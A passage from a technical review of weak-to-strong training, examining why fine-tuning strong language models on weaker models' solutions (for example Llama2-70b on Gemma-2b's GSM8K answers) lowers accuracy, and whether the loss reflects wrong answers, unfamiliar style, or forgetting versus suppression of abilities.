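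Supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B's answers alone made both students worse at answering questions. The researchers then trained the students on the same pairs with preference tuning, which makes a model more likely to produce the better answer in a pair and less likely to produce the worse one. This raised the students' average F1, a 0–100 measure of word overlap with a reference answer, to 52.9 for Qwen3-8B and 51.3 for Tülu3-8B.

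The comparison shows that a weaker model's answers can contain useful information and still harm a student that imitates them. The paper attributes the harm to the lower quality of the 4B model's answers, including faulty reasoning and stylistic quirks. Those two causes are hard to tell apart from F1 scores, because a student that learns to give wordier answers can lose points even when its answers are right.

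The other study, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), used instruction-following models as both supervisors and students. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct supervised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct supervised Llama3-8B-Instruct. The researchers scored the students before and after this training on AlpacaEval2 and Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares each reply with one from a reference model. Their own method raised the students' scores, but some of the other weak-to-strong methods they tried lowered them.

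The choice of weak text also had a large effect on the scores for ordinary fine-tuning. The two versions tested are labeled "pre" and "post", apparently for the weak model's outputs before and after its own preference training. The Qwen student averaged 23.4 with the "pre" version and 35.9 with the "post" version, and the Llama student averaged 14.1 and 27.2. A gap of 12 or 13 points is large enough to determine whether a student finishes above or below its starting score.

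## Ablations: wrong answers against the way weak models write

A weak supervisor's solutions are wrong more often than the student's own, and they are written in another model's style. Either property could lower the student's score. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues ran ablations on GSM8K, changing one property of the training data at a time and training the student again. The largest loss to explain is Llama2-70b's, which scored 27 points lower after naive fine-tuning on Gemma-2b's solutions than with few-shot prompting.

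### Training on the student's own solutions

Each of the 7,000 training questions had two solutions, one written by the weak supervisor and one by Llama2-70b with four of the supervisor's solutions in its prompt. The team fine-tuned separate copies of Llama2-70b on the two sets of solutions, and further copies on only the solutions whose final answers matched the answer key. A real weak-to-strong setting would have no answer key, so the filtered runs serve only to analyse the drop in performance.

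| Training data for Llama2-70b | Llama2-7b as supervisor | Gemma-2b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (few-shot baseline, examples by the supervisor) | 59.06 | 56.48 | 61.56 |
| All the supervisor's solutions | 42.38 | 29.04 | 61.33 |
| The supervisor's solutions with correct answers | 54.21 | 46.40 | 67.55 |
| All the student's own solutions | 59.14 | 58.61 | 62.32 |
| The student's own solutions with correct answers | 64.29 | 63.86 | 66.64 |

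Students that trained on all their own solutions scored 0.1 to 2.1 points above the few-shot baseline, so fine-tuning itself did not lower scores here. Wrong answers did not always do harm either. Assuming Llama2-70b solved the training questions at about the same rate as the test questions, about 44% of its own solutions in the Gemma-2b experiment were wrong, and training on all of them did not lower its score.

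### What a perfect answer check recovers

Removing Gemma-2b's wrong answers raised the student from 29.04% to 46.40%. This recovered 17.4 of the 27.4 lost points, or 63%, but left the student 10 points below the few-shot baseline. The same filter recovered 11.8 of the 16.7 points lost with Llama2-7b. Training on Mistral-7b's outputs had caused almost no loss, and training on only its correct solutions put the student 6 points above the baseline.

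The two properties interact, so the share of the loss that wrong answers cause isn't fixed at 63%. Replacing all of Gemma-2b's solutions with the student's own raises the score by 29.6 points before any filtering, and removing the wrong answers then adds only 5.3. The second gain is small partly because the student's solutions contain fewer wrong answers, but the comparison also suggests that a wrong answer does more damage in the supervisor's words than in the student's.

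The filter changes the amount of data as well as its accuracy. Yang and colleagues give the sizes of the filtered sets only for MATH, where 644 of Gemma-2b's 6,000 solutions (10.7%) had correct answers, close to its 11.6% accuracy on the test. If its accuracy on the GSM8K training questions was also close to its test accuracy, the student trained on about 1,760 correct solutions instead of 7,000 mixed ones. Some of the 17 points may then come from training on less of the weak model's text. The remaining 10 points may come partly from having too few examples, most of them probably for easy questions.

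On MATH, the student scored 11.0% after training on 448 Gemma-2b solutions, 15.6% after training on the 644 correct solutions, and 10.0% after training on all 6,000. The reported accuracies imply that at least 32% of the 448 were wrong. Reducing the amount of weak text therefore helped little unless the wrong answers were also removed. With 500 test problems, the gap between the two small sets is only about two standard errors, so this is suggestive evidence that accuracy matters more than quantity. A random sample of 1,760 unfiltered solutions on GSM8K would have been a better test.

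### The same questions and answers from two authors

The cleanest comparison uses another filter, which needs no answer key. The researchers kept the questions on which the supervisor and Llama2-70b gave the same final answer, then trained one student on the supervisor's solutions and another on Llama2-70b's. The two training sets are the same size, have the same questions and final answers, and differ only in the text that leads to the answer.

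GPT-4o then checked up to 1,000 solutions from each set and counted a solution as fully correct only if it found no error in any step.

| Supervisor | Correct final answers, both sets | Fully correct, supervisor's text | Fully correct, student's text | Student after supervisor's text | Student after its own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 87.97% | 73.1% | 73.8% | 42.91 | 59.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 89.82% | 72.5% | 76.5% | 53.68 | 61.71 |
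| Mistral-7b | 92.38% | 80.1% | 77.9% | 65.96 | 65.43 |

With Gemma-2b, the two sets are almost equally accurate at both levels, but the students trained on them differ by 16.3 points, more than eight standard errors. Something about Gemma-2b's text other than its measured accuracy caused the harm. The gap is 8 points with Llama2-7b and disappears with Mistral-7b. In the Llama2-7b comparison, the student's own solutions also had somewhat better steps, which may explain part of the gap.

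The gap follows the supervisors' ability. Mistral-7b was about as good at GSM8K as the prompted Llama2-70b, and Gemma-2b was the weakest of the three supervisors. Belonging to the same model family can't explain the pattern. Llama2-7b shares a developer and a training recipe with the student, but training on its outputs still lowered the student's score by 8 points. Training on outputs from Mistral-7b, which comes from another company, didn't lower the score.

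A second round of training supports the same conclusion. The two students solved the training questions again, and the researchers trained fresh copies of Llama2-70b on the solutions where those two agreed. Llama2-70b had now written both sets, but the copy trained on solutions from the student that had learned from Gemma-2b scored 45.03%, while the other scored 60.12%, so the gap barely closed. Whatever was harmful in Gemma-2b's solutions had carried over to the solutions of a much larger model, and from there to the next student.

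The step check is the weak point of the matched comparison, because a judge can miss faulty reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined models trained on valid reasoning for school-level mathematics. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of their correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid solutions passed every check of form and arithmetic, and failed only when the researchers checked which quantities depended on which. If Gemma-2b's solutions contained more hidden faults of this kind than Llama2-70b's, errors would explain some of the 16 points.

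### Closeness to the student's own text

Yang and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model learns more effectively from solutions close to what it would write itself. They also mention step accuracy and the solutions' format as possible causes. Format probably matters little, because Llama2-70b had four of the supervisor's solutions in its prompt when it wrote its own, and would have followed their layout.

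The usual measure of closeness is perplexity. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the student assigns to each token before training. A perplexity of 1 means that the student would have written the text with certainty. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to choosing each token from four equally likely ones.

Closeness matters to the training loss because tokens the student finds less likely produce larger gradients. A model computes a raw score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the student gives the target token probability p, the derivative of the loss −log p with respect to that token's raw score is p − 1. The gradient on that score therefore has size 0.1 when p is 0.9, and 0.95 when p is 0.05. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which studies web-browsing agents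 that learn from a stronger model's corrections, reports that the loss is largest on the tokens most foreign to the student. These are mostly in the written reasons for an action, where the teacher's style is hard to separate from its content.

On this account, training a model on its own text is safe largely because it changes the model so little. The student's scores fit this, since training on all its own solutions left it within about 2 points of prompting. Text from other sources isn't necessarily harmful, though. Llama2-70b reached its strong ceiling on GSM8K, about 72%, by training on correct solutions it had not written. People wrote about half of them, and the rest came from the earlier project that supplied the extra problems. The ceiling is 8 points above the student's score after training on its own correct solutions in the Gemma-2b experiment. The weak supervisors trained on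 similar data and probably wrote in a similar style.

So an unfamiliar style can't be the whole cause of the loss. More likely, unfamiliar text changes the student more, for better or worse depending on its content. The ceiling model also trained on 7,000 solutions, while the set on which Gemma-2b and Llama2-70b agreed probably had no more than 2,000. Nobody trained Llama2-70b on the reference solutions to just the questions in that set.

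### Rewording the same solutions

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tested closeness by changing the wording of solutions while trying to keep the content fixed. GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 1,000 training questions and paraphrased its own solutions. The researchers sorted the versions into sets with low and high perplexity for the student. The students were two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama2-13B-chat. The table gives their GSM8K scores, with perplexity in brackets.

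| Student | Zero-shot baseline | Writer | After familiar wording | After unfamiliar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 41.3 | GPT-4 | 60.0 (2.20) | 54.7 (5.58) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 41.3 | Claude | 58.6 (2.36) | 49.4 (5.96) |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 35.0 | GPT-4 | 42.4 (2.21) | 38.0 (4.19) |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 35.0 | Claude | 43.3 (2.04) | 32.6 (3.36) |

Training on familiar wording gave higher scores in all four rows, and also in the eight comparisons on algebra and common-sense questions. In the last row, wording seems to determine whether training helps at all, since the unfamiliar version left the student 2.4 points below its zero-shot baseline, though that gap is only a little over one standard error. The same row has the smallest difference in perplexity but the largest difference in score, so perplexity is evidently only a rough guide to the damage. Some paraphrases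 may also have introduced mistakes or dropped steps.

Ren and colleagues also had Mistral-7B-Instruct rewrite the human solutions to GSM8K in its own style. About 74% of the rewritten solutions passed an answer check, and training the model on those gave 51.0% accuracy, against 43.4% for the human originals. Training only on correct solutions that the model had written unaided gave 44.9%, hardly better than the human text. The best result thus came from human reasoning in the model's own words.

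Other experiments in rewording disagree about how much the words themselves matter:

- Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, had Gemma-2-27B-IT, a chat model, paraphrase the human solutions to MATH. The score of a 9-billion-weight Gemma student rose from 30% with the originals to 37%. But the paraphrases lowered perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87, too little to be a convincing cause of 7 points. The larger model may have made the steps clearer, although its instructions told it to add no detail.
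- *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes training models to explain an answer after giving it. Explanations by the student itself worked better than a stronger model's explanations, and also better than those same explanations in the student's vocabulary. In that case, rewording did not bring the benefit of self-written text.

*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) provides evidence from outside mathematics. Qwen3 students were trained to summarise court opinions using summaries by Qwen3-14B, GPT-5-mini or human experts. Students covered the arguments better when trained on sources with lower perplexity. The expert summaries did the most harm to the largest student, whose zero-shot summaries were already strong. A ranking of three sources is weak evidence for any single cause, but the result shows that unfamiliar text can lower a capable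 student's score even when experts wrote it.

### Why the closest text is not the best

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text with the lowest perplexity always trains the best student, as it should if only closeness mattered. The researchers, a different team from the one that ran the GSM8K ablations, used 11 teachers and 5 base models as students. Each teacher solved 5,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers averaged three runs for each of the 55 teacher-student pairs. They measured surprisal, the average of −log p over the tokens, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

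With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, solutions by Magistral-Small had the lowest surprisal among the listed teachers, 0.55, and training on them gave a score of 47.6. Solutions by Qwen3-8B had a surprisal of 0.65 and gave 52.0, and those by GPT-OSS-20B had a surprisal of 1.36 and gave 42.7. A student learns little from text that is very familiar and has difficulty learning from text that is very foreign. The team's measure divides the sum of the tokens' ranks by the sum of their surprisals, where rank 1 is the token that the student considers most likely. A low ratio marks text that the student would seldom write but whose tokens are still among its top choices. Across the five students, this ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the results of training.

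Most of those teachers were better at mathematics than their students, so the finding is less informative about how much harm weak solutions do than about how well good ones teach. The same caution applies to *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024), which found that correct solutions by the student itself were worth about twice as many from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), two methods that use self-written solutions likewise had the highest averages, but the survey warns that the comparison covers a single model and dataset. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025), by contrast, scores fell sharply when the solutions came from an already fine-tuned copy of the same base model. The paper's explanation is that good training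 data also needs variety and quality.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), which trained Gemma2-27B on correct solutions by Gemma2-9B and, separately, on its own. When each model made one attempt per problem, the 27B model's own solutions were better training data. But the 9B model can make three attempts with the compute the 27B model needs for one. At equal compute, the 9B model's solutions covered more problems and included more distinct solutions to each, and training on them raised the 27B model's MATH score by a relative 4 to 6% over training on its own. This advantage depended on using an answer key to filter out wrong solutions. Without the filter, more than 65% of each model's solutions were wrong, and the 27B model's own were slightly better for training. The two models are also fairly close in ability,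 as Mistral-7b and the prompted Llama2-70b were on GSM8K.

### How far students copy flawed reasoning

To study errors separately from closeness, Chandra and colleagues took all the solutions from one model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, and varied how many were flawed. They prompted it to write thoroughly flawed solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its correct ones. The student was the base model Gemma-2-2B, which scored 12% zero-shot and 17% with four examples in the prompt.

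| Share of flawed solutions | Student's accuracy | Training loss at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 8% | 0.59 |

The starting loss, another measure of how unfamiliar the text is, hardly changes from row to row, while accuracy falls by 15 points. Bad reasoning in familiar language can therefore lower a student's accuracy below its few-shot baseline, and eventually below its zero-shot one. Each score is the best from its training run, so all of them may be too high.

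Ordinary wrong solutions did much less harm. Training only on the same writer's failed attempts at the problems brought the student to 19%. On GSM8K, 594 failed attempts brought it to 40%, compared with 38% for as many successful ones and 29% for human solutions. Chandra and colleagues read ten failed attempts and found only minor problems in six, while four of ten solutions with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. Llama2-70b could train on thousands of its own wrong answers without getting worse, perhaps because their errors were similarly minor. Weak models probably make more errors of understanding, like the missed "twice" in the roommates problem. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires an exact sequence of operations, failed attempts were much less useful, bringing Gemma-2-2B to 16%, compared with 36% for successful ones.

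Setlur and colleagues found that a student can also learn false patterns from correct answers with irrelevant or incorrect steps, so that adding more of these solutions leaves accuracy flat or lowers it. But students don't always pick up the flaws. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, Gemma2-9B's correct answers on MATH had faulty reasoning 7% more often than Gemma2-27B's. Yet when Gemini 1.5 Pro checked the trained students' correct answers, it flagged faulty reasoning about equally often whichever model had written the training data.

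## Studies of forgetting: whether the ability is erased or suppressed

Llama2-70b scored 29% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on Gemma-2b's solutions, compared with 56% from few-shot prompting. These scores don't show whether the model lost some of its ability to solve the problems or kept the ability but stopped using it. If it kept the ability, a little more training might reverse the drop.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of abilities that a neural network already had when it trains on something new. Researchers normally measure it on old tasks: a model trains on chemistry questions, for example, and gets worse at programming. Most weak-to-strong experiments instead test the student on the task it has just trained on, so the losses they find are not forgetting in the usual sense. In both cases, though, a lower score can have several meanings:

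- **The skill is gone.** No prompt brings it back, and the model would have to learn it again.
- **The skill is present but no longer triggered.** The model could still solve the problem but gives a short or careless answer. A different prompt or brief retraining restores the score.
- **Only the answer format changed.** The model solves the problem but puts the result where the automatic marker doesn't look. Better marking restores the score without any change to the model.

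In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining revived abilities that had seemed lost. One explanation they mention is that a fine-tuned model misidentifies which of its learned behaviours a question requires. This explanation would fit weak-to-strong training well if weak outputs mainly indicate which existing abilities to use. Bad outputs could then lead the strong model to use the wrong abilities without erasing the ones it needs.

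### Mathematics training that lowered mathematics scores

Training on a stronger model's outputs can also lower a score. In *Synthesis by Design*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 39,000 problems and solutions based on GSM8K and MATH. They fine-tuned three far less capable base models on this set and on equally large samples from five existing datasets. The table gives the results for Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B. The first row shows the model's score before fine-tuning, apparently zero-shot.

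| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.55 | 46.20 |
| Xu and colleagues' set | 78.01 | 39.70 |
| MAmmoTH | 74.68 | 40.78 |
| MetaMath | 69.83 | 27.66 |
| MathScale | 64.37 | 39.16 |
| MathCoder | 61.87 | 31.16 |
| Math-Shepherd | 44.73 | 23.94 |

All six datasets lowered Qwen-2-7B's MATH score, by 5 to 22 points, and three also lowered its GSM8K score. The same data greatly improved the other two base models, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, which started below 10% on both tests because they followed instructions poorly. Qwen-2-7B could already show much of its ability when prompted, so training could raise its scores less and lower them more.

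Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting. In an appendix, they count the problems that Qwen-2-7B solved before training on their dataset but got wrong afterwards, which made up 9.1% of MATH and 2.5% of GSM8K. The MATH score fell by only 6.5 points, so the model must also have solved some problems it had missed before, about 2.6% of the total. A fall of 6.5 points means that at least 6.5% of the answers went from right to wrong, whatever the cause, so we can't tell from the count whether the model lost a skill or stopped using it.

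The appendix also compares the two models' answers to one question. The original model wrote a long answer that drew on background knowledge, and the fine-tuned model wrote a narrower one. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning suppresses the retrieval of mathematical knowledge, which is different from erasing it. A few-shot prompt or brief retraining could have tested this, but the appendix includes neither.

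### A collapse that a few updates reversed

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, did test for recovery. The study examined whether repeating the same worked solutions makes a model's reasoning fragile when someone later trains it on something else. The starting model was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved 94.7% of 221 test problems from the middle and upper levels of MATH. Sheikh trained copies of it with LoRA on the model's own correct solutions to other problems:

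- The drilled model saw 579 solutions about eight times each.
- The once-trained model saw 4,480 solutions once each.
- The fresh-solution model worked through the drilled model's problems just as often, but with a different correct solution each time.

Each copy had 140 updates and still solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh then trained all three on unrelated text. One pass through 8,544 everyday instructions with human-written responses took the drilled model from 95.4% to 86.0%. Two harsher tests used only 20 updates, but at three times the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). The drilled model fell to 59.3% after training on the same kind of instructions, and to 22.5% after training on puzzles whose target outputs were answers without any working. The other two models stayed above 94% throughout. The fresh-solution model had seen as few problems as the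 drilled one, so the repeated texts caused the fragility.

For all these scores, Sheikh started every response with the marker that opens the model's reasoning block, because after the harsher instruction test none of the models opened it unaided. Without the marker, each model solved about a third of the problems or fewer. Adding it brought the once-trained model back to 94.7%, so that model still had the skill but didn't use it without the marker. An ordinary zero-shot test would have suggested that most of the skill was gone.

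Opening the block was not enough for the drilled model, which often stopped after a few lines. After the answer-only puzzles, its median response was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for the once-trained model. Sheikh tried two more remedies that did not change the weights. The first accepted a correct final number even if it was not in the required box. The second added "Wait" whenever a response ended early or without a boxed answer, up to eight times, so that the model continued.

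| Drilled model's accuracy | After instructions | After answer-only puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning block opened | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Numbers outside the box also accepted | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Nudged with "Wait" | 71.7% | 26.1% |

Format explains 8 to 10 points of the loss. The drilled model lost more than the once-trained model, and nudging recovered 41% of that extra loss after the instructions but only 6.5% after the puzzles. After the puzzles, the nudged responses were much longer, and nearly half reached the length limit, but few more were right. Sheikh had decided beforehand to count the reasoning as lost if at least half of the extra loss remained after nudging, which it did in both cases.

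Retraining led to the opposite conclusion. Sheikh trained the broken models on the base model's correct solutions to problems none of the models had seen. A single update, on 32 examples, took the drilled model from 59.3% to 84.7%. Five updates closed 98% of its gap to the once-trained model. Three other drilled models recovered about as far, including one that had fallen to about 1%. The once-trained model barely changed under the same training, so the extra practice hadn't just made every model better.

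The updates might still have taught the drilled models some mathematics. To check, Sheikh retrained two of them on the base model's responses to general chat prompts, which showed how to open the block, reason and then answer, but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates closed 98% of the gap for the model drilled on instructions and 97% for the one drilled on puzzles. The mathematical skill must have survived even though the prompts had failed to bring it out, so a failed prompt is weak evidence that an ability is gone.

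None of this training used a weaker model's outputs. The worked solutions were correct and came from the model itself or, in some runs, from the stronger gpt-oss-120b, and the later stages didn't aim to teach mathematics. The experiments are therefore evidence only about the mechanism. They show that a model can lose most of its accuracy on a test through fine-tuning and still recover the ability within a few updates. They don't show whether a student trained to copy thousands of flawed solutions would recover as easily.

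LoRA may also have helped the recovery, because it leaves the original weights unchanged, but Sheikh did not test full fine-tuning. Llama2-70b was also trained on weak solutions with LoRA, so removing the correction BA that LoRA adds would restore the original model. It is still unknown whether the model's original ability is accessible with the correction in place.

Sheikh's starting model was also close to its maximum score before any training. In a separate experiment, Sheikh taught copies of it to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a fixed number of tokens, which the base model almost never managed. The harsher instruction test wiped out that skill in all three versions, including the one that had seen each solution once, so new skills may be more fragile than skills from pretraining.

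### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. The best predictor they found was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on questions from the new task. If p₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to question x, and p(y | x) is the trained model's probability for the same answer, then

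KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ_y p₀(y | x) log [p₀(y | x) / p(y | x)],

averaged over the questions x. The divergence is zero if training has not changed the probabilities, and it grows as the starting model's usual answers become less likely. In practice, researchers draw answers from the starting model and average the difference between log p₀ and log p.

Suppose a model solves a type of problem by algebra half the time and by drawing up a table the other half. If training shifts the proportions to 90% and 10%, the divergence is

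0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

If it shifts them to 99% and 1%, the divergence rises to about 1.61. So the measure is most sensitive to behaviour that was common in the starting model and has almost disappeared from the trained one.

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. Among models with similar scores on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their old performance.

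The team measured the relationship more precisely in a small network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further only on whether digits were odd or even, then measured how much worse it had become at recognising clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

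Because the network was small, the team could also work out which correct labels would change it least. For an image of a 4, any even digit counted as correct, so many sets of labels were equally accurate. Supervised fine-tuning on the set that changed the network least caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended less on the type of training than on how much the training data changed the network.

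### Why a model's own samples move it less

Reinforcement learning trains a model on text that the current version of the model writes, which researchers call on-policy text. This text is always something the model might have written anyway, which may not be true of another model's text.

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it trains on the model's own answers and can also push the model away from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately. On the science questions, sampling answers from the current model and training only on the correct ones caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that used wrong answers as negative examples, but took all its text from elsewhere, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

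Their theory gives a reason. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability a. If it keeps only its correct answers, in their original proportions, the new distribution q is the closest one to the old distribution p₀ that is always correct, and

KL(q ‖ p₀) = −log a.

For a model that is right 56% of the time, this is about 0.58. Other always-correct distributions, such as one that gives every answer in a textbook's wording, are further from the starting model. The team proves that, under certain conditions, repeated updates of this kind lead to the always-correct model closest to the starting model. The proof uses the divergence with its arguments swapped, KL(p ‖ p₀). In the digit experiment, that version predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

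Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between the two types of training with chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. In one condition, the students trained on correct answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is larger than any of them. The table gives the average loss in points on tasks other than the one each student trained on.

| Student | Task trained | Supervised fine-tuning on the 70B model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
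|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Following instructions | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Arithmetic puzzles | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Following instructions | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General knowledge | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Arithmetic puzzles | 29.2 | −0.3 |

All the supervised students improved on the task they trained on, so testing only that task would have missed the damage. Weak or incorrect data can't explain the damage, because a larger model wrote the training text and a filter removed the wrong answers.

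Students still forgot a great deal when they trained on correct answers they had written themselves before training began, but they forgot little or nothing when they wrote a new set at the start of each epoch. This is probably because the model changes during training, so its original answers gradually stop resembling what it would now write. The forgetting is consistent with the finding that Llama2-70b could train on its own solutions without losing accuracy on GSM8K, because that test measured the trained task and this one measured other tasks.

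Chen and colleagues explain the contrast with two directions of KL divergence, this time between the model and the training target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the difference to the source of the samples, which come from the target distribution in supervised fine-tuning and from the model itself in reinforcement learning. In a simulation with bell curves, one peak stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. Fitting samples from the target drew probability away from the old peak, while learning from the model's own samples moved the new peak into place and left the old one largely unchanged. When the model had only one peak, however, learning from its own samples caused slightly more forgetting. The explanation therefore depends on the model already having separate behaviours, which seems likely for a language model but is hard to check.

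### Limits of the KL measure

A large divergence does not always mean that a model has lost, or will lose, an ability. Chen and colleagues report that KL divergence did not always track forgetting in their experiments. Sheikh measured a divergence of 0.111 per token in the drilled model, meaning the base model's own reasoning had become about 10% less likely at each token. Training another model on solutions close to the base model's most likely wording, without repeating texts, produced three-quarters of that divergence, but the model had no unusual losses on either of the harsher tests. In an arithmetic task, a model with a very low divergence still lost 27 points.

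A more basic limit for weak supervision is that the divergence measures how far a model has moved, but not whether its answers have become better or worse. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to predict losses on other tasks, so it can't by itself predict the score on the task the weak supervisor taught. It could help explain side effects, such as a student becoming worse at writing after learning mathematics from weak solutions.

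### A recovery test for weak outputs

A direct test would start with a student that lost accuracy after training on a weaker model's outputs, such as the Llama2-70b copy trained on Gemma-2b's solutions, and try progressively stronger ways to restore that accuracy. The original strong model would go through the same steps.

The first step is to give the trained student the few-shot prompt that brought the original model to 56%, and to check by hand for correct answers that the automatic marker missed. If the student also reaches about 56%, training on the weaker model's outputs changed only how it responds to questions without examples. If it stays near 29%, the skill may still be there, as it was in Sheikh's drilled model.

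Next, researchers would sample many answers to each question. If the student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A correct solution that appears 5% of the time has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 50 attempts, which would show that the student can still produce it. But GSM8K answers are often small whole numbers, so a model can reach the right one by luck or faulty reasoning. Researchers would use Gemma-2b's own results over 50 attempts to estimate how often this happens, and checking the steps would help to remove lucky answers.

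The last step is brief retraining on solutions that the strong model wrote before the weak training, to problems outside both the training and test sets. The key measurement is speed. With S for the student's score before retraining, Sₖ for its score after k updates and P for the few-shot baseline, the recovered share of the loss is

(Sₖ − S) / (P − S).

Sheikh decided in advance to count the ability as suppressed if the student regained at least three-quarters of its lost accuracy within five updates. The student supervised by Gemma-2b would have to rise from 29.0% to at least 49.6%. Retraining a second copy on the strong model's answers to non-mathematical questions could test whether the updates restore a way of answering or teach new mathematics. Slow recovery would be harder to interpret, because the weak solutions may have taught faulty methods that take time to unlearn even if the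 old skill survives.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Somerstep and colleagues report this test, though students in both studies lost accuracy after training on a weaker model's outputs, and it is unclear whether anyone else has run it. Some of their results are easier to explain by suppression. After training on about 100 pirate answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to offer any rhymes for "instruct", but so little text is unlikely to have erased its knowledge of rhyming words. Erasure is more plausible for Llama2-70b, which went through about 1,750 updates on solutions with faulty mathematics, but its low score alone doesn't show whether the ability was erased or suppressed.

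## Theory: when fitting weak outputs must make a model worse

Whether weak training erases an ability or only suppresses it, the training objective gives a reason to expect the loss. For a question x, let w(y | x) be the probability that the weak supervisor writes the answer y, and p(y | x) the probability that the student does. Averaged over many answers sampled from the supervisor, the loss that training lowers is

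−Σ_y w(y | x) log p(y | x) = H(w) + KL(w ‖ p).

H(w) is the entropy of the supervisor's answers, which measures how varied they are, and it does not depend on the student. The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so the student minimizes the loss by reproducing the supervisor's distribution, including its mistakes.

A student that reached this point would score the same as its supervisor, so its gain over prompting would be W − P, which is negative whenever the prompted strong model is better than the supervisor. When Gemma-2b supervised Llama2-70b on GSM8K, W − P was 25.17 − 56.48, or about −31 points. The measured change was −27 points, which put Llama2-70b 88% of the way from its few-shot score to its supervisor's score. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, it moved 66% of the way.

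### What keeps a student from copying everything

Students usually don't fit their supervisors' outputs perfectly, and any advantage they have over their supervisors depends on this. Training may end after a few epochs, when the student has learned the supervisor's most common behaviors but not its rarer mistakes. If only a small layer on top of fixed features is trained, the student may be unable to represent the pattern behind some of the mistakes. Pretraining may also have made certain answers so likely that a limited number of updates doesn't change them.

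Errors in fixed labels can average out. Suppose a weak classifier gets 30% of its labels wrong, with no pattern that the student can detect. The student's best prediction is then a probability of 0.7 for the correct class on every question. Its answer is the class with the higher probability, so it is always right. This advantage over the weak classifier shrinks if the student trains until it memorises individual labels, or if the errors follow a pattern it can learn.

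In a written solution, the student must produce every step itself. Random errors in the weak solutions can still cancel out if the student always writes the most likely next token, because the correct step may remain the most common. But if the student samples from its probabilities and gets each of four steps right 70% of the time, only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of its solutions will be free of errors. Neither method removes habits found in most of the weak solutions, such as skipping a step or answering in one line, because training reinforces them.

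Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove how closely a student's error must follow its supervisor's in classification. Let E_w and E_s be the errors of the supervisor and the trained student, each measured as a KL divergence from the correct probabilities. Let D be the KL divergence between supervisor and student. Then, for some positive constant A,

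E_w − A√D ≤ E_s ≤ E_w + A√D.

The researchers point out a paradox in this result. The student can be much better than its supervisor only if D stays large, but the goal of training is to make D small. Their bounds don't cover the student before training, but they imply that training must make the student worse if its error was already below E_w − A√D. Because the theorem doesn't give a value for A, it can't be used to predict when a real pair of models will meet this condition. The theorem also concerns probabilities, which can get worse without a change in accuracy.

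### A strong model that mixes several concepts

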